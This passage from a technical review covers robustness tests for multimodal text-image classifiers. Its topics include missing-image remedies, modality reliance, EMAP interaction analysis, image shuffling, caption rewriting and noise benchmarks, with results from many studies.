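Sui and colleagues propose a correction called Geodesic Unlearning, which edits one layer of the trained model. In the layers where text and image mix, the input directions that produced the strongest responses in the jointly trained model had rotated away from those of the text-only model. The rotation was larger where the loss was larger, with a correlation of 0.91 over the 27 combinations after standardising within each family of models.

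The correction writes the layer's weight matrix as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top + R$$

where $V$ holds the eight strongest input directions, $U$ the matching output directions, $\Sigma$ their strengths, and $R$ everything else. It then rotates $V$ towards the corresponding directions of the text-only model, by three quarters of the angle between them, and leaves $U$, $\Sigma$ and $R$ alone. To choose the layer, it adds two standardised measures: how far the directions have rotated, and how much further misclassified examples lie on the wrong side of the class boundary than correctly classified ones.

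The correction raised the cross-attention model's F1 without images by 3.25 points on hateful memes, 1.41 on the X-rays and 8.06 on SNLI-VE. It lowered F1 on SNLI-VE by only 0.11 points when the image was present. The gain was much smaller for the CLIP classifiers and nearly zero for BLIP-2.

But simpler remedies did better. Sui and colleagues also retrained three of the models from scratch with a loss that counts each example once with its image and again without it at half weight. The table gives F1 on SNLI-VE when the image is missing.

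| Remedy | Cross-attention fusion | CLIP, averaged vectors | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.35 | 74.15 | 70.64 |
| Geodesic Unlearning | 74.41 | 75.58 | 70.65 |
| Retraining with and without images | 79.92 | 76.31 | 75.05 |
| Switching to a separate text-only model | 81.85 | 76.52 | 77.51 |

Retraining lowered scores on complete examples by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Switching does not lower these scores, because the original model still handles complete examples. Geodesic Unlearning needs a text-only model as its reference, so anyone who can apply it already has the model in the last row. Its advantage is that only one model has to stay in memory afterwards. It also takes 7–22% less time than retraining, even including the time to train the reference model.

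The correction can also lower accuracy more than it raises it. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, it raised accuracy by 2.13 points without images and lowered it by 3.39 points with images. Three earlier methods for missing inputs, SMIL, Flex-MoE and DyMo, did worse than a plain null input on both hateful memes and X-rays.

### Reliance on different data

Classifiers relied almost entirely on text for the crisis posts, but misinformation data show the opposite pattern. In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) combined five image encoders, five text encoders, three ways of fusing them and three final classifiers, and trained every combination on three datasets, for a total of 675 comparisons. They measured macro-precision, the share of correct predictions within each predicted class, averaged over the classes.

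| Dataset | Points lost without images | Points lost without text |
|---|---|---|
| MiRAGeNews | 21.68 | 6.48 |
| MMFakeBench | 9.62 | 6.61 |
| VLDBench | 8.96 | 1.39 |
| All 675 comparisons | 13.42 | 4.83 |

Removing the image reduced performance more than removing the text in 76% of the comparisons. The 95% interval around the average loss without images is narrow, from 12.20 to 14.69 points, but it reflects the spread between configurations, and three datasets are too few to predict the loss on a fourth.

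MiRAGeNews consists of AI-generated news, which may explain why results on it depend so much on images. A classifier that recognises the traces of an image generator can flag a post without comparing the picture with the claim. Removing the images could cause the same large drop in performance whether the classifier relies on those traces or makes the comparison, so removal alone doesn't show whether a misinformation detector checks one modality against the other.

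### Text that overrides correct evidence

An average loss can also hide posts on which a modality makes the prediction worse. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in sentiment analysis of video clips, where a speaker's words, voice and face can convey conflicting sentiments. In one example, a speaker says sarcastically that there is nowhere they would rather be.

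Their main model passes text, audio and video features through a small language model. They trained it with modalities randomly removed, and it learned a placeholder for each one, so it can handle any subset. They sorted the test clips of four datasets using human labels for each modality separately, or the predictions of single-modality models where those labels were missing. When all the modalities agreed with the correct label, the model was right 90–98% of the time. On conflict clips, where the text suggested the wrong label and the voice or face suggested the right one, it was right 17–59% of the time with the text included and 63–87% with the text removed.

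So the model could often classify these clips correctly from the voice and face, but adding the text led it to the wrong answer. Selection explains part of the contrast, since these are by definition the clips on which text misleads. On ordinary clips the text helps, so a test that reports only the average would show it as a valuable input.

Wang and colleagues also collected 620 clips whose words suggest the wrong sentiment and tested models on them without further training. The best model classified 32.7% correctly. Adding a transcript to the muted video lowered the scores of three VLMs by 46 to 53 points. All of these were open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Within one family, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 160 clips correctly and the 7-billion-parameter model only 178.

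However, a high score on such clips doesn't prove that a model uses the voice and face. Reversing a text-only model's answers gives the correct answer for 94.4% of the 620 clips, but for only 0.7% of another 280 clips, in which the words are right and a facial expression or gesture misleads. A tester therefore needs both kinds of clip.

The proposed remedy, CoVeR, trains the model to make a separate prediction from each modality. It then stops training the combined prediction on examples where the voice or face prediction disagrees with the text prediction. This reduced overriding only slightly. Among the clips that the model classified correctly without text, adding the text made 30.1% wrong, compared with 32.2% before CoVeR. Letting a confident voice or face prediction overrule the combined one at test time had a larger effect. On one dataset, it raised accuracy on conflict clips from 58.6%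 to 72.3% but lowered it from 93.7% to 86.8% on clips where the modalities agreed.

### Reliance on single posts

Some studies try to determine, for each post, which modality the answer comes from. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for two misinformation benchmarks, Fakeddit and MMFakeBench, using three methods and a vote among them.

Their first method uses the Shapley value, which divides the payoff of a cooperative game among the players according to what each one adds. The modalities are the players. The payoff $V$ is the number of modalities in the input if the prediction is correct, and 0 if it is wrong. The image's share is

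$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\text{image}) + V(\text{both}) - V(\text{text})\big]$$

and the text's share is the same with the two swapped. If a model is right about the flood post from the image, right from both, and wrong from the text, the image gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 2 - 0) = 1.5$ and the text $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 2 - 1) = 0.5$. The post then counts as biased towards the image.

Subtracting the text share from the image share gives $V(\text{image}) - V(\text{text})$. The term for the combined input cancels, so the verdict depends only on whether the image-only and text-only predictions are right. Lin and colleagues get these predictions from separate image-only and text-only models, which suits their purpose of finding biased examples in a benchmark but gives no information about a particular combined classifier. The verdict "balanced" also doesn't distinguish examples that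 both single-modality models get right from those that both get wrong.

The second method adds up how strongly a VLM's attention connects the image tokens and the text tokens to the answer. The third splits each input into core and irrelevant content and estimates how much each part affects the prediction, directly or in combination. Lin and colleagues compared the results with human judgements on 300 examples and found that the vote was more reliable than single methods, but that the results depended on which detector they used. The methods also agreed less on biased examples, which such a tool is meant to find, than on balanced ones.

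A simpler way to test one classifier is to record its own predictions on each post with both inputs, with only the text, and with only the image. Later image tests can be most informative on posts where removing the image changes the prediction.

### Stripping out the interaction with EMAP

A classifier can depend on both modalities without ever combining them. It might compute one score from the text and another from the image and add them up. Such a classifier is called additive:

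$$f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$$

Any part of the prediction that can't be written this way is cross-modal interaction. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) introduced empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), a way to remove that part from a trained classifier and measure how much it contributed.

The method takes $N$ test posts and runs the classifier on every text with every image, including all the combinations that never occurred. It works on the raw scores for each label, before they become probabilities. For post $i$, it then computes

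$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

The first term is the average score when the post's text is paired with every image, and the second is the average score when its image is paired with every text. Both contain the overall average, so the third term subtracts it once. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes closer to the original scores, measured by squared error over all $N^2$ pairs. The tester then compares the accuracy of the projected scores with that of the original scores.

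Two small examples show what the projection removes. In the first, a classifier scores whether a text and a picture belong together.

| | Photograph of the bridge | Photograph of a cake |
|---|---|---|
| Text about the flood | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Text about a birthday | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every row, every column and the whole table average 0.5, so the projected score is $0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$ in all four cells. The scores no longer differ between cells because neither the text nor the picture carries any information about the answer by itself.

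In the second, a classifier scores how likely the post is to report damage to infrastructure.

| | Photograph of the bridge | Photograph of a cake |
|---|---|---|
| Text about the flood | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Text about a birthday | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The rows average 0.8 and 0.2, the columns 0.6 and 0.4, and the whole table 0.5. The top left cell becomes $0.8 + 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.9$, which is its original value, and the other three cells are also unchanged. The flood text adds 0.6 with either picture, and the bridge picture adds 0.2 with either text, so there is no interaction to remove.

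A 2 by 2 table is additive when its two diagonals have the same sum. An additive classifier therefore can't accept both true pairs and reject both swapped ones at a fixed threshold, which means it can't reliably detect mismatched pairs. But Hessel and Lee point out that additive functions can express 14 of the 16 possible yes/no rules on one fact from the text and one from the image, including "yes only if both are true". The two exceptions are "exactly one is true" and "both or neither is true".

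The method needs $N^2$ evaluations, which would be 912,025 for the 955 crisis posts. If a classifier encodes the text and the image separately, each encoder runs only 955 times, and only the small network on top has to run for every pair. But a VLM or a model with cross-attention has to process each pair in full. For large test sets, Hessel and Lee suggest repeatedly taking random samples of about 500 posts, each of which needs about 250,000 evaluations.

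They first checked the method on tasks that require interaction between the modalities. On synthetic data where the label depends on the product of the two inputs, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Both datasets contain questions about pictures, and their developers had balanced them to make it harder to guess the answer from one modality.

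They then tested seven tasks built from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit posts, which nobody had balanced in this way. On six of them, including two Instagram tasks about how text and image relate, the projection lowered the best model's score by at most 0.2 points, and the original and projected predictions agreed on more than 95% of posts. On the seventh, which involves classifying whether a tweet's words appear in its picture and whether the picture adds meaning, F1 fell from 53.4 to 51.0.

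One of the Twitter sentiment tasks shows why comparing models' accuracy isn't enough to establish that a model relies on interactions between text and image. A model that can multiply text features by image features reached 80.9% there, against 76.1% for a linear model that only adds them. The better model still scored 80.7% after the projection, which removes interactions, so nearly all of its advantage came from making better use of each modality separately.

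These results concern models from 2020, and current ones may combine text and image more. The results also don't prove that the tasks need no interaction between the two. The models may have failed to learn it, perhaps because the datasets were small. EMAP also depends on the classifier's scores for odd combinations, such as the flood text with the cake, which were not in the training data and may get erratic scores.

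### Shuffling the images

A less compute-intensive form of re-pairing gives each text the image from one other post, chosen at random, and scores the predictions against the text's original label. The classifier runs once per post. All the images are real, which avoids the problems of blank images and zeroed features.

Shuffling removes both what a post's own picture contributes by itself and its interaction with the text, while EMAP removes only the interaction. Suppose the roles in the second table above were reversed, so that the picture moved the score by 0.6 and the text by 0.2. The flood text with the bridge would still score 0.9 and the birthday text with the cake 0.1. Swapping the pictures would change these scores to 0.3 and 0.7, making both answers wrong at a threshold of 0.5. EMAP would still leave the original scores unchanged. A drop in performance under shuffling therefore shows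 that the classifier relies on the pictures, but EMAP is needed to find out whether it relates them to the text.

Shuffling can also distort the measurement, because a wrong image can contain evidence for a wrong label and a missing image can't. This may be why random images hurt the models in *The Alignment Illusion* more than missing ones did. In Sui and colleagues' experiment on A-OKVQA, missing images hurt slightly more than shuffled ones. Accuracy was 50.8% with the right image, 39.9% with shuffled images and 38.9% with none.

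The label distribution also affects the result of shuffling. More than half of the crisis posts are "not humanitarian", so a post with that label will usually receive another picture from the same class, and the drop in score will understate how much the classifier relies on pictures. Reporting the drop for each class separately shows this effect. A tester can also shuffle only among posts with the same label. The new picture then still points to the right class but no longer belongs with the text, so a drop in score suggests that the classifier uses details of the particular pair. This is only a rough substitute for EMAP, because pictures in the same class can also differ in how clearly they show it.

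### Using reliance to interpret other image tests

The flip rate under shuffling helps interpret the flip rates under milder changes to the picture. Suppose blurring changes 4% of one classifier's predictions and 8% of another's, while shuffling changes 5% and 40%. The first classifier's flip rate under blurring is lower because it relies little on pictures, and blurring disturbs it almost as much as a completely different picture does. The second relies on pictures far more and keeps most of its predictions when they are blurred.

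Reporting both rates is better than reporting their ratio, which becomes unstable when shuffling changes very few predictions. If shuffling changes a VLM's answers about as often as rerunning it does, the model is hardly using the images on this task, and passing a blur or crop test is no evidence that it is robust.

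## Rewriting the caption

Dilution and attribute insertion add text to a caption. People also reword captions without meaning to add anything, for example when they soften the tone, shorten the text, translate it, or ask a chatbot for a better version. A caption rewriting test imitates these edits. The new wording is meant to keep the original meaning, and the image is unchanged, so the correct label should stay the same.

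The table shows five kinds of rewriting, using the flood post ("No way across since last night. We are fine.").

| Kind | Rewritten caption | What may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "We haven't been able to cross since last night, but we're OK." | Very little |
| Change of tone | "There may be no way across since last night. We seem to be fine." | The sender now sounds unsure |
| Summary | "Cut off but fine." | The time is gone, and so is the crossing |
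| Translation and back | "No passage since yesterday evening. We are well." | "No passage" could also mean a closed road |
| LLM rewriting | "Access has been unavailable since last night; however, all residents remain safe." | "All residents" is a new claim |

A large language model (LLM) can produce any of the other four kinds, but it often makes several changes at once and adds words typical of LLM text.

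These rewrites can change how the text relates to the image. A program that rewrites captions usually doesn't receive the image, so it can't tell which words depend on what the image shows. In the flood post, "across" connects the text to the bridge. "Access has been unavailable" means nearly the same when read alone, but it could also refer to a locked gate. The label is still clear if the photograph shows the fallen span. If the photograph showed only brown water at the edge of a road, the label might depend on the word "across".

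The program can also pick the wrong meaning of a word. It could rewrite "The crane hasn't moved all morning" as "The lifting machine has stood idle all morning", which is reasonable based on the caption alone but wrong if the photograph shows a bird.

### Scientific claims checked against a figure

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested rewriting on a task where the image contains the answer. A model receives a claim from a scientific paper and a figure or table, and decides whether the image supports or refutes the claim. They used 788 claims from the SciClaimEval dataset, which pairs each claim with the original image, which supports it, and an altered version, which refutes it.

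An LLM rewrote each claim in five ways: to correct the grammar, improve the fluency, match the style of a particular conference, impress reviewers, or sound more cautious. Each type of rewrite had five prompts, and each claim received one of them at random. Every prompt included an instruction not to change the facts. In two other conditions, the LLM inserted one word from a list, either a hedge such as "approximately" or a decorative word such as "noteworthy".

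Eleven open-weight VLMs, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, judged each claim and image ten times. The share of runs in which a VLM answered "support" is its estimated probability of support.

Wu and colleagues report F1 and paired accuracy, the share of claims that the VLM accepts with the supporting image and rejects with the refuting one. Comparing paired accuracy before and after rewriting shows the effect of the new wording.

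The 11 models, seven kinds of change and two scores gave 154 comparisons with the original claims. Only ten showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The score fell in eight of these and rose in two. Six of the eight falls were for gemma-4-31B. The table lists the significant changes in paired accuracy.

| Model | Rewrite | Original claims | Rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|---|
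| gemma-4-31B | More cautious | 0.610 | 0.557 |
| gemma-4-31B | To impress reviewers | 0.610 | 0.565 |
| gemma-4-31B | More fluent | 0.610 | 0.579 |
| InternVL3-8B | More cautious | 0.208 | 0.135 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | More fluent | 0.353 | 0.401 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' accuracy is robust, which is roughly right, but the test could have missed small losses. The cautious tone lowered paired accuracy in nine of the 11 models, and the average fall across all 11 was 2.0 points. If rewriting changes the result for 15% of the 788 claims, the 95% confidence interval for one model's change in accuracy is about ±2.7 points, so a true loss of two points would often go undetected. InternVL3-38B lost 6.5 points, more than gemma-4-31B did, but the fall was not significant, probably because the model ran on only 436 of the claims.

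Some of the stable results are also weak evidence of robustness, because accuracy on the original claims was already too low for rewording to reduce it much. InternVL3-2B had a paired accuracy of 0.041 on the original claims, while guessing would give 0.25. It answered "support" in 84% of runs with supporting images and 81% with refuting ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

The probabilities changed more consistently than the accuracy did. The table gives the range of average changes in the probability of "support" across the 11 models.

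| Change to the claim | With supporting images | With refuting images |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious tone | +0.018 to +0.062 | +0.024 to +0.090 |
| One hedging word | +0.004 to +0.025 | +0.014 to +0.037 |
| To impress reviewers | −0.065 to −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.010 |

The cautious tone raised the probability significantly in every model, with both kinds of image. A single hedging word also raised it significantly in every model when the image refuted the claim. Grammar correction, fluency and conference style had little effect.

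These shifts rarely changed the verdict because most probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. For example, the majority answer is still "refute" when the probability moves from 0.10 to 0.15. A less certain classifier could change many more of its answers after the same shift.

Some individual predictions also changed far more than the average. In one claim, the results "indicated" more bacterial categories in clinical samples than in cultures. A cautious rewrite changed "indicated" to "suggested" and made a few other small changes, and Qwen3-VL-8B's probability that the image supported the claim rose from 0.0 to 0.9. The image did support the claim, so the rewrite corrected an error.

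### Whether hedging changes the meaning

A higher probability of "support" is not a mistake if the hedged claim is easier to support than the original, as it often is. Suppose a paper reports that 46.6% of participants finished primary school, and the altered table shows 47.1%. The original claim is false, but "approximately 46.6%" is arguably true, so a careful reader should be more willing to accept it.

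Wu and colleagues' annotation guidelines treat a hedge before a number as a change of meaning, but treat changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as a change of tone only. The second classification is debatable, since a method can outperform another without doing so consistently.

Four of the researchers compared rewrites of 282 claims with the originals, and in 81.8% of their judgements the meaning was the same. The figure was lowest for claims rewritten to impress reviewers (74.5%) and highest for those with one decorative word (90.0%). On the 109 claims that two people judged, kappa was 0.25, while Gwet's AC1, an agreement statistic less affected by uneven labels, was 0.71. The annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but often disagreed about which rewrites had them. One annotator found a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%.

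The check probably understates how often hedging changed the meaning. In the two hedging conditions, a filter rejected rewrites with a hedge just before a number, unit or comparison, and the annotators saw only the rest. The filter rejected 26.3% of the cautious rewrites, and the annotators found a change of meaning in 21.9% of their judgements on the remainder. Counting every rejected rewrite as a change of meaning gives an upper estimate of about 42%, since some of the rejected hedges probably didn't change the meaning.

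Filtering the rewrites barely reduced the shift. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the cautious tone raised the probability by 0.055 with supporting images and 0.044 with refuting ones, compared with 0.062 and 0.045 before filtering. Rewrites from a second model produced similar shifts. Hedged numbers therefore don't explain the whole effect, but some of the remaining rewrites still change the meaning, so the experiment can't completely separate the effect of tone from that of meaning.

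Stronger wording has the same problem. In one original claim, a model "excelled in Writing". In the version written to impress reviewers, it "attains peak performance" on writing tasks, and the VLM's probability of support fell from 0.9 to 0.0. A model can excel without having the highest score, so a stricter standard may have been appropriate for the rewritten claim.

Hedging is therefore safer to run as a directional test. When the caption makes a weaker claim about something the image shows, the probability of support should not fall, though it may rise modestly. The label-preserving test should include only rewrites whose hedges don't change the checkable facts.

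### Larger drops in text-only detection

Studies of text-only misinformation detection report much larger effects. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection*, found that the accuracy of GPT-4o fell from 85.1% to 75.7% after simple paraphrasing, and to 65.7% after "LLM whitewashing". They don't give the rewriting prompts or report checking that the meaning stayed the same, so some of the drop may come from changed content. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), a LLaMA model classified about 37% of the articles in one dataset correctly after the most damaging style changes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

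The main difference is probably the evidence available to the model. A text-only detector without sources has little to go on except what it already knows and the article's style, so changing the style removes or reverses much of its evidence. In Wu and colleagues' task, the figure still contains the answer after the claim is reworded. Cui and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their system, which adds web search and other tools to GPT-4o, lost 4.4 points after paraphrasing and 9.5 after whitewashing, about half as much as GPT-4o alone.

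The direction of the rewriting matters too. *MANTIS* (2026), a text-only study of fake news, tested detectors by giving false articles a neutral or mainstream style and true articles a sensational one, which pushes both groups towards the wrong label. Wu and colleagues used the same instructions whatever the correct label was.

### News, memes and medical images

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Drifting Away from Truth*, rewrote the captions of real news photographs and tested six VLM-based detectors. They prompted GPT-4o to reword each caption without changing its meaning. Some of the rewrites were mild. In one, volunteers who "fight to contain" a bushfire instead "work to control" it, and the place and day stay the same.

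Rewriting the caption while keeping the photograph changed the share of real posts that the detectors recognised as real by between −5.5 and +0.2 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest fall, from 89.2% to 83.7%. Replacing the photograph with a generated variant and keeping the caption lowered the share by 9.7 to 40.0 points, so the wording mattered much less than the image in this test.

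These detectors also received outside evidence, such as the titles of web pages where the image had appeared. A new caption doesn't change those titles, which may be one reason the effect was small. Systems that use the caption as a search query have an additional weakness, because a paraphrased claim can change which evidence they retrieve (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*).

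For fake posts, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to invent a new false caption instead of rewording the old one, so the experiment doesn't show whether polishing a false post's caption helps it pass as real. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) tests emotional rewrites of text-only news and leaves multimodal tests to future work.

Published tests on hateful memes seem to rarely use rewrites that preserve the label. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) edits the text or the image of 490 hateful memes to remove the hate, which changes the label. A label-preserving rewrite would have to keep the hateful implication, which may depend on a single word whose meaning changes beside the picture.

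Some VLMs are far more sensitive to the wording of a question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, gave nine VLMs reworded yes/no questions about chest X-rays and found flip rates from 3% to 37%. Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6–8% of answers, and reordering the sentence changed 10–15%. Asking about a finding in a different way, such as "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?", changed 25–35%. "Any sign" arguably requires weaker evidence, so some of these flips may be reasonable, as with hedged claims.

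A low flip rate can also come from ignoring the image. On one set of questions, MedGemma-27B changed its answer after rewording about half as often as MedGemma-4B did (9.4% against 18.2%). But it also gave the same answer with a blank image 85.0% of the time, against 66.4% for the smaller model. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest a trade-off between consistency and use of the image. Three models are too few to establish one, and the third, CheXagent, doesn't fit well. It changed its answer after rewording most often (28.1%), but it kept its answer without the image 71.2% of the time, more often than MedGemma-4B did.

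### Running a rewriting test

The rewrites should match the changes captions usually go through before they reach the classifier. A relief organisation might receive translated and shortened posts, while a news platform might receive many captions polished by a chatbot. Typing errors and random word swaps are better tested separately, because they damage the text instead of rewording it.

The tester should fix the prompts before the test begins. Using several prompts for each kind of rewrite and assigning one to each post at random, as Wu and colleagues did, makes the result depend less on the wording of any one prompt. The rewriting model shouldn't receive the correct label, because it might add hints about the label to the caption. The tester should also record the model's version and sampling settings.

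Next, the tester marks the details that connect each caption to its picture, such as people, places, times, numbers and words like "across", and tells the rewriting model to keep them. Showing the model the picture may help it interpret ambiguous words like "crane", but the model may then describe the picture and dilute the original caption. A quick comparison of the marked details before and after rewriting will catch many of these faults.

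Annotators then relabel a sample, viewing the image beside the new text. They can also say whether the image and text make sense together, a question from the study of hateful memes. If they accept the rewritten text on its own but answer "no" to this question, the rewrite has probably broken the link to the image.

The test needs a neutral rewrite as a control, such as grammar correction by the same LLM. When the image refuted the claim, gemma-4-31B changed its verdict on 11.8% of claims after a cautious rewrite, but also on 5.7% after grammar correction. Around half of the changes might therefore have occurred with almost any rewrite, or if the model had been run again on the same claim. The control also helps detect whether the classifier is reacting to the fact that an LLM wrote the text. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) cites earlier work in which fake news detectors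 were more likely to label LLM-written text as fake.

Some rewrites should also change a fact in the caption, to catch a classifier that ignores the caption. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* paraphrases a caption and then changes a fact in the paraphrase.

When each post has several rewrites, the tester should report how many there are and how the flips are counted. If each rewrite has an independent probability $r$ of changing the prediction, the probability that at least one of $k$ rewrites does so is

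$$1-(1-r)^k$$

With $r = 5\%$ and four rewrites, this is 18.5%. The rate per rewrite applies to an ordinary user, who sends one version, while the rate for at least one rewrite is closer to what an attacker who can try them all would achieve. In *MANTIS*, one Llama model failed on 41 articles only after a change of style, on 42 only after a change of emotion, and on 82 only after a change in how the article encouraged readers to engage with it. Testing only one kind of rewrite would have missed most of these failures.

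### Training on rewrites

Rewrites can also serve as training data. *MANTIS* prepares six rewrites of each training article. At every training step, it selects the rewrite on which the detector currently has the highest loss and trains the detector on that rewrite together with the original.

On the GossipCop dataset of entertainment news, 5.06% of the detector's correct answers became wrong under at least one rewrite, compared with 8.61% for an earlier method trained only on style changes. On political news, the rates were 7.51% and 8.64%, but that test set has only 90 articles, so the difference is about one article.

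Generating the rewrites and training on them takes considerable extra computation. GossipCop has 6,332 training articles, which means about 38,000 rewrites, and the detector has to process all six versions of an article before each update. Classifying new articles takes no extra computation. On unaltered GossipCop articles, the detector was slightly less accurate than another robust detector. The main test uses the same kinds of rewrite as the training, so the gain may be smaller for a new kind.

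The multimodal detector in *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines each video's original text with neutral, formal and sensational versions written by an LLM. Removing the rewrites lowered performance on both of the paper's datasets. Because this design needs rewrites for every new video, it takes more computation to run than a detector that only uses rewrites in training. Better performance on a standard benchmark isn't direct evidence that the detector withstands rewriting.

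Other defences improve consistency but lose some accuracy. Sadanandan and Behzadan put every question into one fixed template, which lowered the flip rate of MedGemma-4B from 15.6% to 12.4% and its accuracy from 78.2% to 77.6%. Suppressing one internal feature that responds to formal wording lowered the flip rate to 10.8% and accuracy to 76.9%. A template suits questions that ask about one finding at a time, but forcing varied captions into one could remove the details that connect them to their pictures.

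Fine-tuning can do more harm. Full fine-tuning of MedGemma-4B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, cut the flip rate on one X-ray collection from 6.7% to 3.3% but lowered accuracy on another from 59.0% to 40.0%. Applying LoRA to only five layers avoided this loss, reducing flips on both collections and raising accuracy on the second to 82.1%.

Training on rewrites also assumes that each one keeps its original label. If some don't, the classifier learns to ignore real changes of meaning. Choosing the rewrite with the highest loss makes this worse, because mislabeled rewrites are likely to have a high loss. In *MANTIS*, annotators found that two of 60 sampled rewrites had changed the facts, but the share could be higher among the rewrites selected for high loss. Similarly, training a multimodal classifier on rewrites that omit details linking the caption to the picture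 risks teaching it to classify without using those details. Repeating the changed-fact and image-shuffling tests after training would show whether either effect has occurred.

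## Noise and corruption in one modality

In these tests, the tester damages one modality and leaves the other intact. Unlike rewriting, which replaces a caption with clean new text, surface noise damages the existing caption or image, as when a sender mistypes a word, a phone blurs a photograph, or a platform compresses it until small squares appear.

Text noise affects characters or words. *Assessing Brittleness of Image-Text Retrieval Benchmarks from Vision-Language Models Perspective* (Hendriksen, Yahya and colleagues, 2024) uses four kinds of typing error: swapped neighbouring characters ("Lnodon"), missing characters, extra characters, and characters replaced by those on nearby keys. Other programs imitate optical character recognition (OCR) errors, such as "app1es" for "apples", or delete, swap and insert whole words. Image noise includes blur, sensor grain from poor light, artificial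 snow or fog, compression, and style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of an artwork.

These changes are a good baseline for the other families because a short program can make thousands of them and most don't change the correct label. Exceptions include deleting "No" from the flood post and blurring the image so much that the bridge's broken span looks whole.

Surface noise doesn't target the relation between image and text. A drop in accuracy may only mean that one encoder handles damaged input poorly, as it might in a text-only or image-only classifier. Noise results can still help in interpreting other tests. If two random typos change as many predictions as a paraphrase does, the classifier is probably unstable under any change to the text, and the paraphrase hasn't revealed a separate weakness.

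### Twelve models and 33 kinds of damage

Qiu and colleagues released the best-known benchmark of this kind in 2022 and published the final version in 2024. It covers 12 models and five tasks: retrieval, visual reasoning, visual entailment, image captioning, and generating images from captions. It applies 17 image changes, each at five severity levels, and 16 text changes. Eleven of the text changes alter characters or words and also have five levels. The other five alter whole sentences, for example by back-translation, and have only one level.

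Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, was the most damaging image change overall, and character errors were the most damaging text changes. Qiu and colleagues concluded that the models were more sensitive to changes in images than in text.

Visual entailment is the task closest to classifying a post, since the model assigns one of three labels to each image-sentence pair. The table gives the test accuracy of one model, TCL, averaged over the severity levels.

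| Image change | Accuracy | Text change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | None | 80.3% |
| Glass blur | 79.3% | Inserted punctuation | 79.8% |
| Brightness | 79.2% | Deleted words | 78.0% |
| Artistic style | 74.7% | OCR errors | 71.8% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | Nearby-key errors | 65.3% |
| Zoom blur | about 71% | Randomly replaced characters | 64.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 76.9% | Average of all 16 | 73.7% |

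On this task, the text changes reduced accuracy more than the image changes did. TCL's accuracy had a relative drop of 8.2% with the text changes and 4.3% with the image changes. For the other two models, ALBEF and METER, the drops with the text changes were 8.6% and 8.4%.

The comparison also depends on which changes go into the average. Six of the 16 text changes damage characters, and they lowered TCL's accuracy by an average of 16.4%. The other ten lowered it by an average of 3.3%, less than the image changes did. A benchmark with fewer kinds of character damage would have reversed the result for this task.

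Only three of the five tasks allow a comparison between the modalities, because captioning has no text input and text-to-image generation has no image input. In visual reasoning, where a model judges a sentence about two photographs, none of the five models lost more to image changes than to text changes on the test set. TCL, for example, lost 4.4% to image changes and 11.0% to text changes. The claim that images matter more therefore rests mainly on retrieval. Image changes harmed six of the seven retrieval models more than text changes did on the Flickr30K photographs. BLIP, for example, lost 9.2% to image changes and 3.9% to text changes.

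One of the visual reasoning results looks like the product of a faulty test. ALBEF's accuracy fell from 83% to about 53%, where guessing would give about 50%, whether the image had sensor noise, fog or altered brightness or the sentence was in the active voice. Real fragility would probably vary with the kind of change, so a mistake in preparing the altered data or running the model on it seems more likely.

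When Qiu and colleagues tested multimodal models, zoom blur was among the most harmful image changes, and character errors did more harm than changes to words or sentences. The same was true of image-only and text-only models, so most of this pattern probably comes from the separate image and text encoders.

### Matching the severity of blur and typing errors

Even a consistent result across tasks would not have shown which modality matters more, because the image and text severity levels have no common scale. For example, level 3 sets a zoom factor for zoom blur and the probability of changing each character for typing errors, and these two settings need not be equally severe.

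Qiu and colleagues compared the image changes with each other using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures, and LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference that equals 0 for identical pictures. They concluded that the different kinds of damage were about equally strong at each level. But at level 5, sensor noise gave an SSIM of 0.19 and an LPIPS of 0.99, while zoom blur gave 0.36 and 0.69. Sensor noise changed the images more by both measures, yet zoom blur harmed the models more. So even for images, these measures don't predict well how much a change will harm the models, and neither measure applies to text.

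Human error rates put image and text damage on a common scale. Annotators label whole posts, some with damaged pictures and some with damaged text, at several strengths. The tester then finds the strengths at which the two kinds of damage cause the same error rate. If annotators mislabel 10% of posts at blur level 4, and also when 15% of the characters are wrong, the classifier's performance losses at those two points can be compared. Annotators should see both modalities because the classifier can also use the intact one.

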